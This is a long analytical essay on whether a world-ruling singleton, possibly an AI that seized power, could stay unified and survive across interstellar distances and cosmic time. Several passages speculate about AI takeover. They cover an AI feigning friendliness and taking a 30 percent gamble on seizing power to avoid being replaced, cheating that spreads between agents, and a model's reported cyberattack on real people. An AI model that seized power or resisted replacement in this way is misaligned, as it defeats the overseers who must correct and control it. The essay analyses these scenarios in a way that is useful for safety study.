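Even a well-meaning singleton would face this problem if its citizens were digital people. If they could copy themselves freely and each copy had a right to an income, the welfare system would quickly go bankrupt, as Bostrom points out. The singleton would have to limit reproduction, which many citizens might regard as a serious loss of freedom. An AI that had seized power might not hesitate to impose such limits. But if one of its own goals was to make more copies of itself, the strongest pressure to reproduce would come from its own copies.

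### What would be cheapest to control?

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, so completely removing any one of them would stop it. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) proposes acting on all three by restricting replication, treating variants of AI models like genetic material and changing what selection rewards. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

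Removing random copying errors takes few resources, but most of the variation that matters would come from learning and redesign. A singleton that banned both would find it hard to deal with anything new.

Rewarding loyal lineages with more copies has a different weakness, because the singleton must first identify which ones are loyal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans who reward AI systems for behaving well. In the model, selection favours no good behaviour at all unless humans choose whom to reward with a minimum accuracy. Breaking the link between success and reproduction would be easier. When a province invented a better method, the centre could test it and teach it to every other province without giving the inventors extra copies.

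Controlling copying directly looks easiest. Every copy needs a computer and electricity, and a singleton can count computers and measure electricity without understanding what any mind wants. If it licensed the factories that made advanced chips, it could limit the number of copies on Earth while still letting them learn and differ. This would require honest inspectors and computers secure enough that a fast-copying mind could not take them over.

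But ideas and habits can also evolve, and they can spread without new computers. In Vaid's experiments, cheating passed from agent to agent through a shared record of their work. No agent copied itself, so a count of machines would not have revealed the problem.

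## Can one authority hold across interstellar distances?

No signal travels faster than light, so a singleton that settled other stars would have to govern them using information that was years old, and its orders would take years to arrive. The delay could be worse for a digital mind than for a person, because a digital mind might think much faster. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed, a one-year delay would be like 1,000 years for a person.

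| Distance | Time for a message and its reply | Thinking time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Other side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Neptune | 8 hours | about a year |
| Nearest star, 4.2 light years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years |
| Across the Milky Way, 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 200 million years |
| Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

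A message from the nearest star to Earth and the reply would take about 8.5 years in total. If the colony there were run by AIs that think a thousand times faster than humans, they would experience that wait as about 8,500 years, which is longer than recorded human history.

### What the centre loses with distance

A centre on Earth could govern a base near Neptune almost normally, as long as the base handled its own emergencies. It could not control events at the nearest star that unfolded in less than eight years, including most wars. It could still rule on slow disputes there and audit the colony's reports, but those reports would be four years old and written by the colony itself.

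Punishment would take much longer. If the colony rebelled, the news would reach Earth after about four years, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 to get there. The rebels would have about 47 years to prepare, or 47,000 years of thinking time.

If a central authority were at one edge of the Milky Way and a colony rebelled at the other, the news would take 100,000 years to arrive, and a fleet sent in response at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million. Two distant colonies that wanted the same planet would reach an agreement or fight over it long before a ruling arrived. If there were colonies in Andromeda, the authority could do little more than send them advice and receive records of past events.

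A singleton could station inspectors and soldiers in every system to carry out audits and punishments locally. But the centre could not check on them in time either, and if they changed sides, the colony would gain an army.

### Colonies that need no orders

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose a solution that doesn't require orders from the centre. Every expedition sets out with the same stable goals, so each colony does what the centre would have wanted. Colonies might still develop different methods for pursuing those goals, so they also carry an identical, perfectly preserved procedure for settling their differences if they meet.

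Suppose two colonies that have been out of touch for 50,000 years send settlers to the same star. They now disagree about whether short-lived software minds count as people. Both carry the same AI judge, archived by their founders, with instructions to run a hundred copies of it, present both sides' arguments and accept the majority's decision. Each colony could run the procedure itself and get the same ruling, without consulting Earth.

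This works only if both sides use the same evidence and accept the result. A colony whose goals had changed might do neither, and the more colonies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will change its goals. If a singleton had a billion colonies, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of abandoning its goals in any million years, the chance of at least one defection in that time would be about 63 percent. Over a billion years, there would be about 1,000 defections.

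An AI that had seized power could not use this solution if its goals referred to itself.

Colonies with identical goals could be described as one singleton or as many agents that agree. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to cover them, since he counts all the cultures that share the same basic values as a single agency, but he also requires the agency to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent as long as every colony keeps the original goals. If one colony abandons them and the others lack the power to stop it, the others are no longer a singleton, even if they still agree with one another about everything.

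### Proving that an order is genuine

If the centre still sent occasional orders, colonies would need to know that they were genuine. The centre could add a digital signature to each message using a secret key, and the colonies could check it using a matching public key. As far as anyone knows, forging a good signature without the secret key takes an impossible amount of computation. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, an open problem in computer science.

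Researchers have broken trusted signature methods before. Rainbow, published in 2005, reached the final round of a US government competition to choose new standards. In 2022, the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could work out the secret key for one version of it in about 53 hours. A singleton would therefore be unwise to rely on one unproved assumption for a million years. If someone broke the signature method after a colony ship had left, the centre could not safely send the ship a replacement method, because a forger could send a fake one with an equally convincing signature.

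An older method avoids such assumptions. The centre and the colony share a long random secret before launch, and use a fresh piece of it to authenticate each message. If a short message carries a 128-bit code, a forger who doesn't know the secret has roughly a 1 in 10^38 chance of success per attempt, however powerful their computers. One gigabyte of shared secret would cover about 60 million messages. But a thief could still copy the secret, and anyone who overthrew the centre would probably get it too.

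### Would the colonies grow apart and fight?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space threatens human survival. According to *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, he thinks geography would make it impossible to govern the colonies as one. Settlers would adapt their bodies and technology to different worlds, their values would diverge, and conflict would follow. Earth would be especially vulnerable because its strong gravity makes it easy to attack and hard to defend. Deudney most fears that someone will steer an asteroid into it.

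Deudney also expects colonies to make government on Earth more repressive. Ian Crawford's 2022 review of *Dark Skies* quotes Deudney's argument that a world government with no outside enemies does not need to organise for war. Once humanity spreads through the solar system, Earth's government becomes "one of many world governments", and the danger from the others may push it towards tyranny. Deudney wants humanity to give up colonising space for at least several centuries.

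Crawford, a planetary scientist, agrees that unregulated expansion would be dangerous, but he thinks a federal world government could include the colonies from the start. Deudney suggests measuring distance by how long communication takes, and Crawford points out that by this measure the solar system is far smaller today than the thirteen American states were in 1787. This is a good reply for human governments, but for the fast digital mind in the table, Neptune is a year away, much further than Georgia was from New Hampshire. Even for people, the nearest star is further away by this measure than any part of the United States has ever been.

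Another critical review, *Dark Skies* (2023) on the Bayesian Investor blog, objects that Deudney gives little support for his prediction that restraint would lead to better results than expansion.

Deudney's argument is about the solar system, since he seems to think settling other stars is infeasible. According to the same summary, he spends little time on advanced AI or digital people. His main reason for expecting divergence is weaker for AI colonies, because machines could have different bodies on different worlds and still keep the same goals. But his point about outside enemies applies directly to an AI singleton, because any colony it can't control could become its first enemy.

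The philosopher Émile Torres made a similar argument about space as a whole in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018). Torres expects colonists to evolve into many species with different ideologies, unable to trust or even understand one another, and argues that no central government could keep the peace over such distances. With weapons that could destroy whole worlds, each civilisation might attack first out of fear.

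Colonies with identical goals would have much less reason to fight, but they would need to know that their goals were still identical. A colony's information about a neighbour 50 light years away would always be at least 50 years old. Fear that a neighbour's goals had changed could therefore start a war even if neither side's had, particularly if striking first was likely to succeed.

### Would secession be permanent?

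Territory is defence-dominant when holding it takes far fewer resources than conquering it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that if star systems were strongly defence-dominant, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. Colonies would then have little to gain from attacking each other, which would make the wars Torres describes less likely.

But if a colony broke away, the others could not retake it. The singleton might lose its unity one system at a time, although the rebels could not conquer their neighbours either. In the earlier example, 1,000 colonies out of a billion defect over a billion years. If they could not expand, they would hold only a millionth of the territory, and the other colonies would still pursue the founders' goals.

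If attacking were easier than defending, loyal colonies could crush a rebellion. But a rebel that armed itself in secret could conquer its neighbours, then use their resources to conquer others. The singleton would therefore recover more easily from small revolts but be more likely to fall to a large one.

There has never been a war over a star system, so the evidence is indirect. MacAskill thinks it is plausible that defenders in space could keep the advantage indefinitely, but he notes that on Earth this advantage has always been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity there would be no new weapons to discover, so an advantage that lasted until then might be permanent.

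The physics of fast travel helps defenders somewhat. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a craft moving at 99 percent of the speed of light with the energy of a grenade. Defenders could therefore scatter dust in an invader's path. An invader that wanted to capture a system would also have to slow down, and it would arrive with only what it had carried, while the defenders would have a whole star's energy.

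Destroying a colony might be much easier than capturing it. A one-kilogram object moving at 99 percent of the speed of light has as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If someone fired it from the nearest star, it would arrive only 16 days after the light from its launch. A planet can't be moved out of the way, though a colony of thousands of moving habitats would be harder to hit.

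A singleton might be able to destroy rebel colonies that it could not reconquer, and the threat alone might prevent some revolts. The threat would be more believable from an AI that had seized power than from a singleton built to protect the colonists.

### Stay small or go first

Armstrong and Sandberg mainly aim to show how few resources a civilisation would need to settle other galaxies. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and use the material to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-replicating machine and a rocket for slowing down.

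| Speed, as a share of light speed | Type of rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take between about 900 and 11,000 years, still a very short time for a singleton that plans to last a billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. If there were ten times as many large dust particles between galaxies as they assume, getting beyond our nearest neighbours would be difficult.

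Escaping would take little energy too. Launching a 15-tonne probe would use about as much energy as the swarm produces in 14 millionths of a second, though the launcher would be hard to hide. Some fugitives might get away for good if they left fast enough, because cosmic expansion could put them beyond pursuit before the authorities worked out which way they had gone.

A singleton could respond by staying small. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that it would need only a few star systems to outlive the Earth, and these could be close enough to communicate with a delay of a few years. It would then have few colonies to keep loyal. But it would have to stop every unauthorised launch, since one missed probe could found a rival with millions of galaxies to itself. A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could also damage several of its systems at once.

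The singleton could instead send its own wave first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a ruling group could place "police probes" throughout most of the reachable universe, solely to prevent anyone else from building there. If the singleton launched them directly instead of hopping from star to star, there would be at most two steps between the original civilisation and any of its colonies. They argue that this would make the colonies easier to control centrally and more likely to keep the same motives. Natural selection would also have very few generations in which to act.

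But police probes would be armed colonies beyond the centre's control. Sending them would replace the risk that a few rebels escape with the risk that some of the singleton's own police, in millions of galaxies, turn disloyal. Both policies would also stop people from leaving to live under a different government, a serious drawback for a singleton meant to serve them.

### When cosmic expansion cuts colonies off

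The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), a signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. Travellers could return or send a message home only from galaxies within half that distance, 8.2 billion light years.

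A singleton would have little need to hurry, because Ord calculates that the reachable region shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year. Waiting a million years would lose it 0.02 percent of the galaxies it could have reached, and waiting ten million would lose it 0.2 percent. It could therefore follow Bostrom's advice and put off distant settlement until it knew how to build loyal colonists. A delay of a billion years, however, would lose it about 20 percent.

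Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how many messages a colony could ever exchange with its home galaxy. Let *R* be the colony's distance in today's terms, and let *v* be the settlers' average speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Light leaving now can cover at most *R*max, about 16.6 billion light years. The settlers' journey uses up *R*/*v* of that budget, because light could have travelled that far in the same time, and each message uses up another *R*. The number of messages, counting both directions, is therefore

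n = Rmax/R − 1/v.

The Milky Way and Andromeda belong to the Local Group, about 55 galaxies held together by gravity. The expansion of the universe will never separate them, so they could exchange messages indefinitely. *n* is about 2,770 for the nearest large galaxy outside the group and about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, which is 230 million light years away.

If *n* is less than one, a new colony can never contact home. Such colonies would make up a quarter of the final territory if the singleton expanded at 10 percent of the speed of light, half at 26 percent, and almost seven-eighths at close to the speed of light.

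Olson points out that a singleton that cared only about its home galaxy would gain nothing from settling such places. Rebels who settled there could never threaten its home, though they might attack its other colonies. If each colony had its own reasons to keep expanding, expansion could continue even if the colonies' goals changed.

Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to cross from the Local Group to its nearest neighbours. Other groups of galaxies will become isolated at around the same time. He calls the time before this the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation. During the era of connection, a war or an ideology could spread from one region to the next, so colonies would have to keep their goals in harmony. Once isolated, they could no longer help or harm one another.

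Bostrom's definition allows many singletons if they are too far apart to interact, so each isolated group of galaxies could have its own. The original singleton would then have broken up without a revolt, and its successors would be permanently safe from each other. A singleton that wanted to stay whole could confine itself to the Local Group or move to a larger cluster such as Virgo, which has about 1,000 galaxies.

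All these limits assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as standard cosmology predicts. If the acceleration weakened enough, distant colonies might never lose contact, and a disloyal colony could remain a threat indefinitely.

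## Could it destroy itself by mistake?

A singleton could keep its territory united and its goals intact and still ruin itself with one bad decision. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) suggests that avoiding this might not take much ability. It introduces the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains this as the level of capability at which a wise singleton, meaning one that is patient and understands existential risks, could go on to take over much of the accessible universe.

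Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that human intelligence already exceeds it, as do some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. A singleton has no competitors, so even a slow-thinking one could spend ten thousand years making its first starship safe.

But calling the singleton "wise" assumes most of what is in doubt here, because a patient ruler that understands existential risks will seldom destroy itself by accident. The threshold is low, so a cautious singleton would not need to be brilliant, but this doesn't establish that a singleton would be cautious, however intelligent it is.

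An AI that could take over the world would almost certainly have the capability. It would probably need some patience too, since the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario makes long-term plans and pretends to be friendly for a while. But outwitting known opponents is different from avoiding a danger nobody has met before. A takeover may even favour AIs that take big risks. If an AI expects its developers to replace it next month, a 30 percent chance of seizing power may be its best option. Once it had won, it would have a reason to become careful, because it would have far more to lose.

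How careful it became would depend on how much it cared about the distant future. Suppose it values each year 1 percent less than the year before. Its entire future, however long, would then be worth at most 100 times as much as the present year, and it would accept a 1 percent chance of destroying everything in exchange for slightly more than one extra year's worth of whatever it wants. Founders who wanted a singleton to serve people could mistakenly make it this willing to risk destruction by giving it the kind of discount rate that economists use for roads and power stations.

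### What unity changes

Bostrom writes of a singleton, "All the eggs are in one basket." Whether this makes ruin more likely depends on how far the damage from a mistake would spread. Suppose the world has ten independent states, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of making a fatal mistake. If the damage stays within a state's borders, the chance that all ten destroy themselves in the same year is 1 in 10^20. A singleton with the same yearly risk as one of these states would last about a century on average.

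If any of these mistakes would destroy the whole world, the comparison reverses. The ten states together face a yearly risk of nearly 10 percent, while the singleton still faces 1 percent. The singleton also has no rival to fight or to hurry it. A singleton therefore reduces the risk of mistakes that nobody could survive, but it makes a mistake worse if a neighbour would have survived and could have helped.

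Neighbours can help a country recover from its own mistakes. In 1958, Mao's government mobilised China's population to kill sparrows because they ate grain. The sparrows had also been eating insects, which then multiplied and damaged crops during a famine. The government stopped targeting sparrows in 1960 and reportedly imported replacements from the Soviet Union, which a world government that had killed every sparrow could not have done.

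Robin Hanson worries about mistakes that build up in a whole culture. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he argues that weak government may have kept past societies healthy by leaving room for competition, which weeded out harmful customs. More competent government would let a society function with much less competition, so its culture could drift further into dysfunction. Societies that used this new power for good aims would do very well, and the others would decline faster than before. Hanson expects the greater variety to be good in the long run, after a painful transition. But that requires many societies, so that the successful ones can replace the rest, and a singleton would have no other society to replace it if it failed.

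Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep its societies and regions diverse to reduce the risk of destroying itself by mistake. But a region independent enough to refuse a disastrous order can also refuse a necessary one.

### A thousand irreversible decisions

Suppose a singleton makes 1,000 decisions that it cannot undo, such as switching on a new kind of machine or replacing its own design, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of ruining it. Its chance of surviving them all is

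0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

To have a 99 percent chance, it would have to reduce the risk of each decision to about 1 in 100,000.

Its own record would be a poor guide to whether it had managed this. After 1,000 safe decisions it might conclude that its methods worked, but more than a third of singletons that ran a 0.1 percent risk with each decision would have the same clean record. Most institutions learn about danger from their own disasters or other people's, but a singleton would have to rely on near misses, simulations and theory.

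The singleton could still become safer. If each decision carried 1 percent less risk than the one before, it would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving, however many decisions it made. But it would have to keep reducing the risk even when nothing had gone wrong for a very long time, when spending on safety looks most wasteful.

### Experiments that could destroy everything

Physicists have worried for decades that a high-energy experiment might set off vacuum decay. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists an officially commissioned study of this and similar dangers at the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven, in New York State.

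Vacuum decay is possible only if empty space is not in its lowest-energy state. A bubble of the lower-energy state releases energy in proportion to its volume, but forming its surface takes energy. In the simplest model, a bubble of radius *R* has energy

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV,

where *σ* is the energy per unit area of the surface and *ΔV* is the energy released per unit volume. A bubble smaller than 2*σ*/*ΔV* shrinks away. A larger one grows at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. *Destroying the universe* compares this to a fizzy drink, in which gas bubbles dissolve again unless they reach a critical size.

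Starting a large enough bubble may take little energy. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) calculates that it would take about 1,000 Higgs bosons (particles of the field that gives other particles their mass) overlapping in a tiny region. Their total energy would be around 500 joules, which a 100-watt bulb uses in five seconds. The main difficulty is arranging them. A collision of only a few particles is so unlikely to produce the right arrangement that Strumia considers even the most energetic cosmic-ray collisions safe.

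The universe's survival so far is little evidence that a machine that made 1,000 Higgs bosons converge would be safe, because collisions between that many particles at such energies have never occurred in nature.

Experts disagree widely about whether anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 20 physicists. On average they gave a 45.6 percent chance that the vacuum can decay at all and, if it can, an 18.8 percent chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger it. On the second question, 11 of the 20 answered zero and five answered 90 percent or more. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about the survey, adds that the second average rises to 36.3 percent among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own assessment highly. With so few respondents,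 all of these averages are weak evidence.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that a galactic civilisation could deliberately trigger decay at about 25 percent. One possible method would need muon accelerators 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and the particles would have to arrive in an almost impossibly precise quantum state.

If these estimates are roughly right, a singleton is unlikely to cause vacuum decay by accident, because it would have to build an enormous and very unusual machine. It could easily ban such machines and notice anyone building one. The ban would prevent it from learning some physics, perhaps including whether the ban was necessary. It would also cover only the dangers that physicists had already thought of.

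### A flawed upgrade

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, which was possible because the update had not affected the technicians themselves. If a singleton installed a flawed upgrade in all its AI systems at once, the systems responsible for repairs would have the same flaw.

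The obvious precaution is a staged rollout, in which the singleton upgrades one region, waits, and then upgrades the rest. Longer waits catch more flaws. If a flaw becomes apparent at a random time, after 50 years on average, a ten-year trial would miss it 82 percent of the time, and a 200-year trial only about 2 percent of the time. One advantage of having no rivals is that a singleton could wait 200 years, which a company with competitors could never do.

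Even a long trial misses flaws that appear only once every region has the upgrade, or only in an emergency. To guard against these flaws, the singleton could keep an isolated reserve, with its own factories and copies of the old systems, that adopted each upgrade a century after everyone else. The reserve would need enough power to take over if the rest of the singleton failed, but it could then also take over when nothing had failed, making it a potential rival. A reserve too weak to threaten the centre would be safer politically, but it might be unable to rescue anyone from a centre that had gone wrong but was still functioning.

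### Acting on a false theory

A singleton could also make an irreversible change because it misunderstood the facts. For example, its scientists might exterminate an ocean microbe they thought was useless, then find that other life depended on it. A false theory about what its goals require could be just as destructive, but in this example the singleton understands its goals and is mistaken only about the biology.

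Today's AI systems provide only weak evidence about how often this would happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and OpenAI's GPT-4o the same information and asked them to predict 100 advances in AI research. The people got 73 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-4o got 52.5 percent, little better than guessing. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. Mythos 5's attempted cyberattack on real people is more recent and closer to this danger, because the model seems to have acted on a false belief that they were simulated. These cases show that being good at reasoning does not guarantee being right about the world. They can't provide an error rate for a singleton, because a system capable of running a world might make neither kind of error.

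Internal dissent would help catch false theories. Suppose three review teams each have a veto, and each independently catches 90 percent of disastrous projects. Only one disastrous project in 1,000 would get through. But if each team also wrongly blocked 10 percent of good projects, the three together would block 27 percent of them. The singleton could tolerate this because it has no competitors to overtake it. The exception would be if one of the blocked projects was a defence it turned out to need.

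A singleton that served people would have another source of dissent, because its inhabitants could complain when a policy hurt them. An AI that had seized power could also listen to complaints, purely for information, but not if it had killed everyone or taught people not to complain.

### Deciding to end it all

Hanson has also argued that a world government risks collective suicide. He compares such a government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. To live to 83, this person would need about 1,000 months in a row without such a mood. Inner conflict helps protect real people, because part of a person may want to die while the rest does not. In a world of many states, if one state destroyed itself, the others would usually survive. A world government would need enough internal disagreement to stop it from acting on a suicidal mood.

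An AI might have nothing like moods, but it could still reason its way to destroying itself, and by its own standards this might not be a mistake. If its goal was to minimise suffering, it might conclude that a universe without life was best. It might also decide that it had finished the task its founders gave it and switch itself off, leaving the inhabitants with no working government or power supply.

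The singleton could require a long series of yearly votes in favour of termination before it destroyed itself. If each vote had an independent 1 percent chance of favouring termination, the chance of ten such votes in a row would be 1 in 10^20. This would protect against passing moods and random errors, but not against a settled conviction, because the same argument would win every year. It would also delay a singleton that had a good reason to stop, such as the discovery that it was causing terrible suffering.

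Founders might want an emergency system for ending a singleton that had become monstrous. But the system could go off by mistake. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each year, it would have a 63 percent chance of ending the singleton within a million years. A system that only dissolved the government and left the inhabitants alive would be much less dangerous.

### Threats that grow slowly

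A singleton would have plenty of time to deal with a slow threat, but very little reason to start today. Damage that grew by 0.01 percent a year would take about 7,000 years to double. Each generation of administrators could reasonably decide that the next would be better equipped to handle it. Human institutions also decay slowly, but a singleton's slow threat could come from outside its institutions, such as a pollutant that gradually corroded every power line.

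Some precautions against other dangers would make slow threats harder to notice. An AI that resets to its original state every day would not remember that the air used to be cleaner. It could learn of the change only from its records, and only if someone had been measuring air quality.

Independent observers can help a singleton notice its mistakes. In 1985, British scientists using ground instruments in Antarctica reported the hole in the ozone layer. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low ozone levels, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. A singleton could support separate groups of observers with different instruments and give them the right to publish without permission. It would have to keep paying them through thousands of years of finding nothing important, and it would have to investigate their false alarms.

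### Dangers that any settlement could trigger

Spreading to other stars protects a civilisation from local disasters. Jordan Stone, who led the survey of physicists, argues that it also creates more places where someone could start a disaster that spreads between stars. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), he considers dangers that could destroy a civilisation of any size, including vacuum decay, hostile self-replicating machines, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. He thinks his list probably includes less than half of the real dangers.

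Suppose each settlement has a 1 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying every settlement, and that survivors can always rebuild what is lost within the century. The chance of losing everything in a given century is then roughly

0.01^n + n/10^9,

where *n* is the number of settlements. With one settlement this is 1 percent. It falls to about 1 in 200 million with five, then starts to rise. With a million settlements it is 1 in 1,000, and the civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years.

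Stone concludes that, over billions of years and a whole galaxy, disaster is effectively certain. This follows only if such dangers are physically possible, no defence works, and the risk per settlement never falls towards zero. One commenter discussing Stone's post objects that most of the dangers fail one of these conditions, since a civilisation could defend itself against self-replicating machines and several of the others rely on doubtful physics. Vacuum decay is the hardest to dismiss on these grounds, because the defences proposed so far are extremely speculative. Strumia suggests, for example, that hitting a new bubble's whole surface with intense particle beams might stop it growing, but there would be almost no time to do this.

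Distance would offer some protection even then. *Destroying the universe* calculates that if settlers spread at nearly the speed of light, the galaxies at the edge of the expansion would survive, because a bubble that started behind them could never catch up. If the settlers travelled more slowly, nearly every settled galaxy could be lost.

Stone's solution is a system of government that spreads with or ahead of the settlers and that nobody can overthrow or avoid. It must know every route to disaster, be able to observe any activity that might lead there, and have the power to stop it. He remarks that some of these requirements basically describe God. He wants a ban on interstellar travel until people can meet the requirements. He also suggests that civilisation could expand in digital worlds instead and use space only for resources.

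A singleton would solve part of this problem. Stone's calculation treats colonies as independent, but colonies that shared the same goals and way of making decisions would not be. If a billion colonies used identical judges to decide whether to run a dangerous experiment, they would in effect make one decision, and the risk from bad judgement would not grow with their number. The risk from accidents would still grow, as would the risk from colonies whose goals had changed, because the centre would learn of those changes too late to intervene.

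The singleton could reduce both risks by making most settlements incapable of causing such a disaster. A colony of mining robots with no laboratory and a strict limit on its energy use could not build a giant accelerator. These restrictions would work well against dangers that need vast equipment, but badly if an undiscovered danger needed only a small laboratory. They would also leave any people living in these settlements with much less freedom to do science.

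Stone's other requirements also create a conflict. A government that knew every route to disaster would hold the instructions for all of them, and its local inspectors would need at least some of this knowledge. Nobody could stop the government from making a mistake if it were impossible to overthrow.

### Do the dangerous decisions run out?

If the 1,000 risky decisions in the earlier example were all about new inventions, they would end at technological maturity. A singleton that survived them would have faced this large risk only once, and its risk could then fall close to zero. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The paper calls a world vulnerable if there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly gets devastated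 by default. Its remedies include much stronger global government and policing, which a singleton would have. These would help the singleton stop other people from using a black ball, but they wouldn't prevent it from drawing or using one itself.

The singleton would still face risky decisions after the last invention. It would have to replace worn-out systems, move industries, respond to changes in its surroundings and perhaps settle new stars. If these routine decisions together carried a one-in-a-billion risk of destroying it each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting another billion years, the same as its chance of surviving the 1,000 inventions.

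A singleton also could not easily tell when it had reached maturity, because a long period without discoveries might just mean that it had stopped looking in the right places. To find out, it might have to run some of the experiments it had banned.

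## What if it meets aliens or another singleton?

A singleton that never made a fatal mistake could still meet someone stronger. This is the main exception Forethought concedes in its case for stability. Surveillance, loyalty tests and control over computers work only inside a singleton's territory. They could keep it stronger than its subjects for a billion years, but they wouldn't ensure that it was stronger than an outsider.

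A singleton with no internal rivals could still fall to an outsider. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and had no serious rival left in his empire, when Francisco Pizarro captured him in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Besides aliens, the outsider could be a second singleton founded by fugitives who escaped the first one's territory.

If a singleton met another power and both had reached technological maturity, the outcome would depend on their resources and position. If only the other power had reached it, the singleton would probably lose no matter what it did. A singleton that had halted technological development to protect its goals would be especially vulnerable to this.

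### When would a meeting come?

The best-known estimate comes from the "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The model starts from the puzzle of why humans seem to have appeared so early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, most of it should appear far in the future.

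In the grabby aliens model, grabby civilisations expand fast, visibly change the regions they occupy and stop newcomers from arising there. If they will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that begins in empty space has to begin early, which would explain why humanity appeared so early. The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps in evolution, how often grabby civilisations begin, and how fast they spread.

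A hard step is an evolutionary change so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If advanced life needs *n* of them, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to divide the habitable period into *n* + 1 equal parts. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which suggests about four steps. Life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Hanson and his co-authors use six as a cautious middle value and consider three to twelve plausible.

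They use humanity's own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often grabby civilisations begin. They assume that our descendants have some chance of becoming grabby soon, and that our place and time are typical of where and when this happens. They can then treat today's date as a random draw from the dates when grabby civilisations begin, even if we never become one.

Because we see no aliens, the model implies that they spread at more than half the speed of light. If they spread slowly, the regions they altered would look much larger than the full Moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they would arrive soon after their light did, so few observers would ever see them coming.

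On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. About one begins per million galaxies, and each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million of them. If humanity's descendants started expanding now, their chance of having met another such civilisation would grow like this:

| Scenario | 1% chance by | 25% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
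| Power of 12, three-quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reviews an earlier model by S. Jay Olson that gives a similar scale, with such civilisations about a billion light years away. Two frontiers each moving towards the other at half the speed of light would meet in about a billion years, ignoring cosmic expansion.

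A singleton that stayed at home would have more than twice as long before contact as one that expanded, because the aliens would have to cover the whole distance. But it would have only the resources of a few stars when they met. A civilisation that had spread at half the speed of light for a billion years would hold about a million galaxies.

### Is anyone there to meet?

Much of the recent criticism concerns the hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose that there may be no hard steps, and that humans appeared late in Earth's history because the planet's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They offer this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

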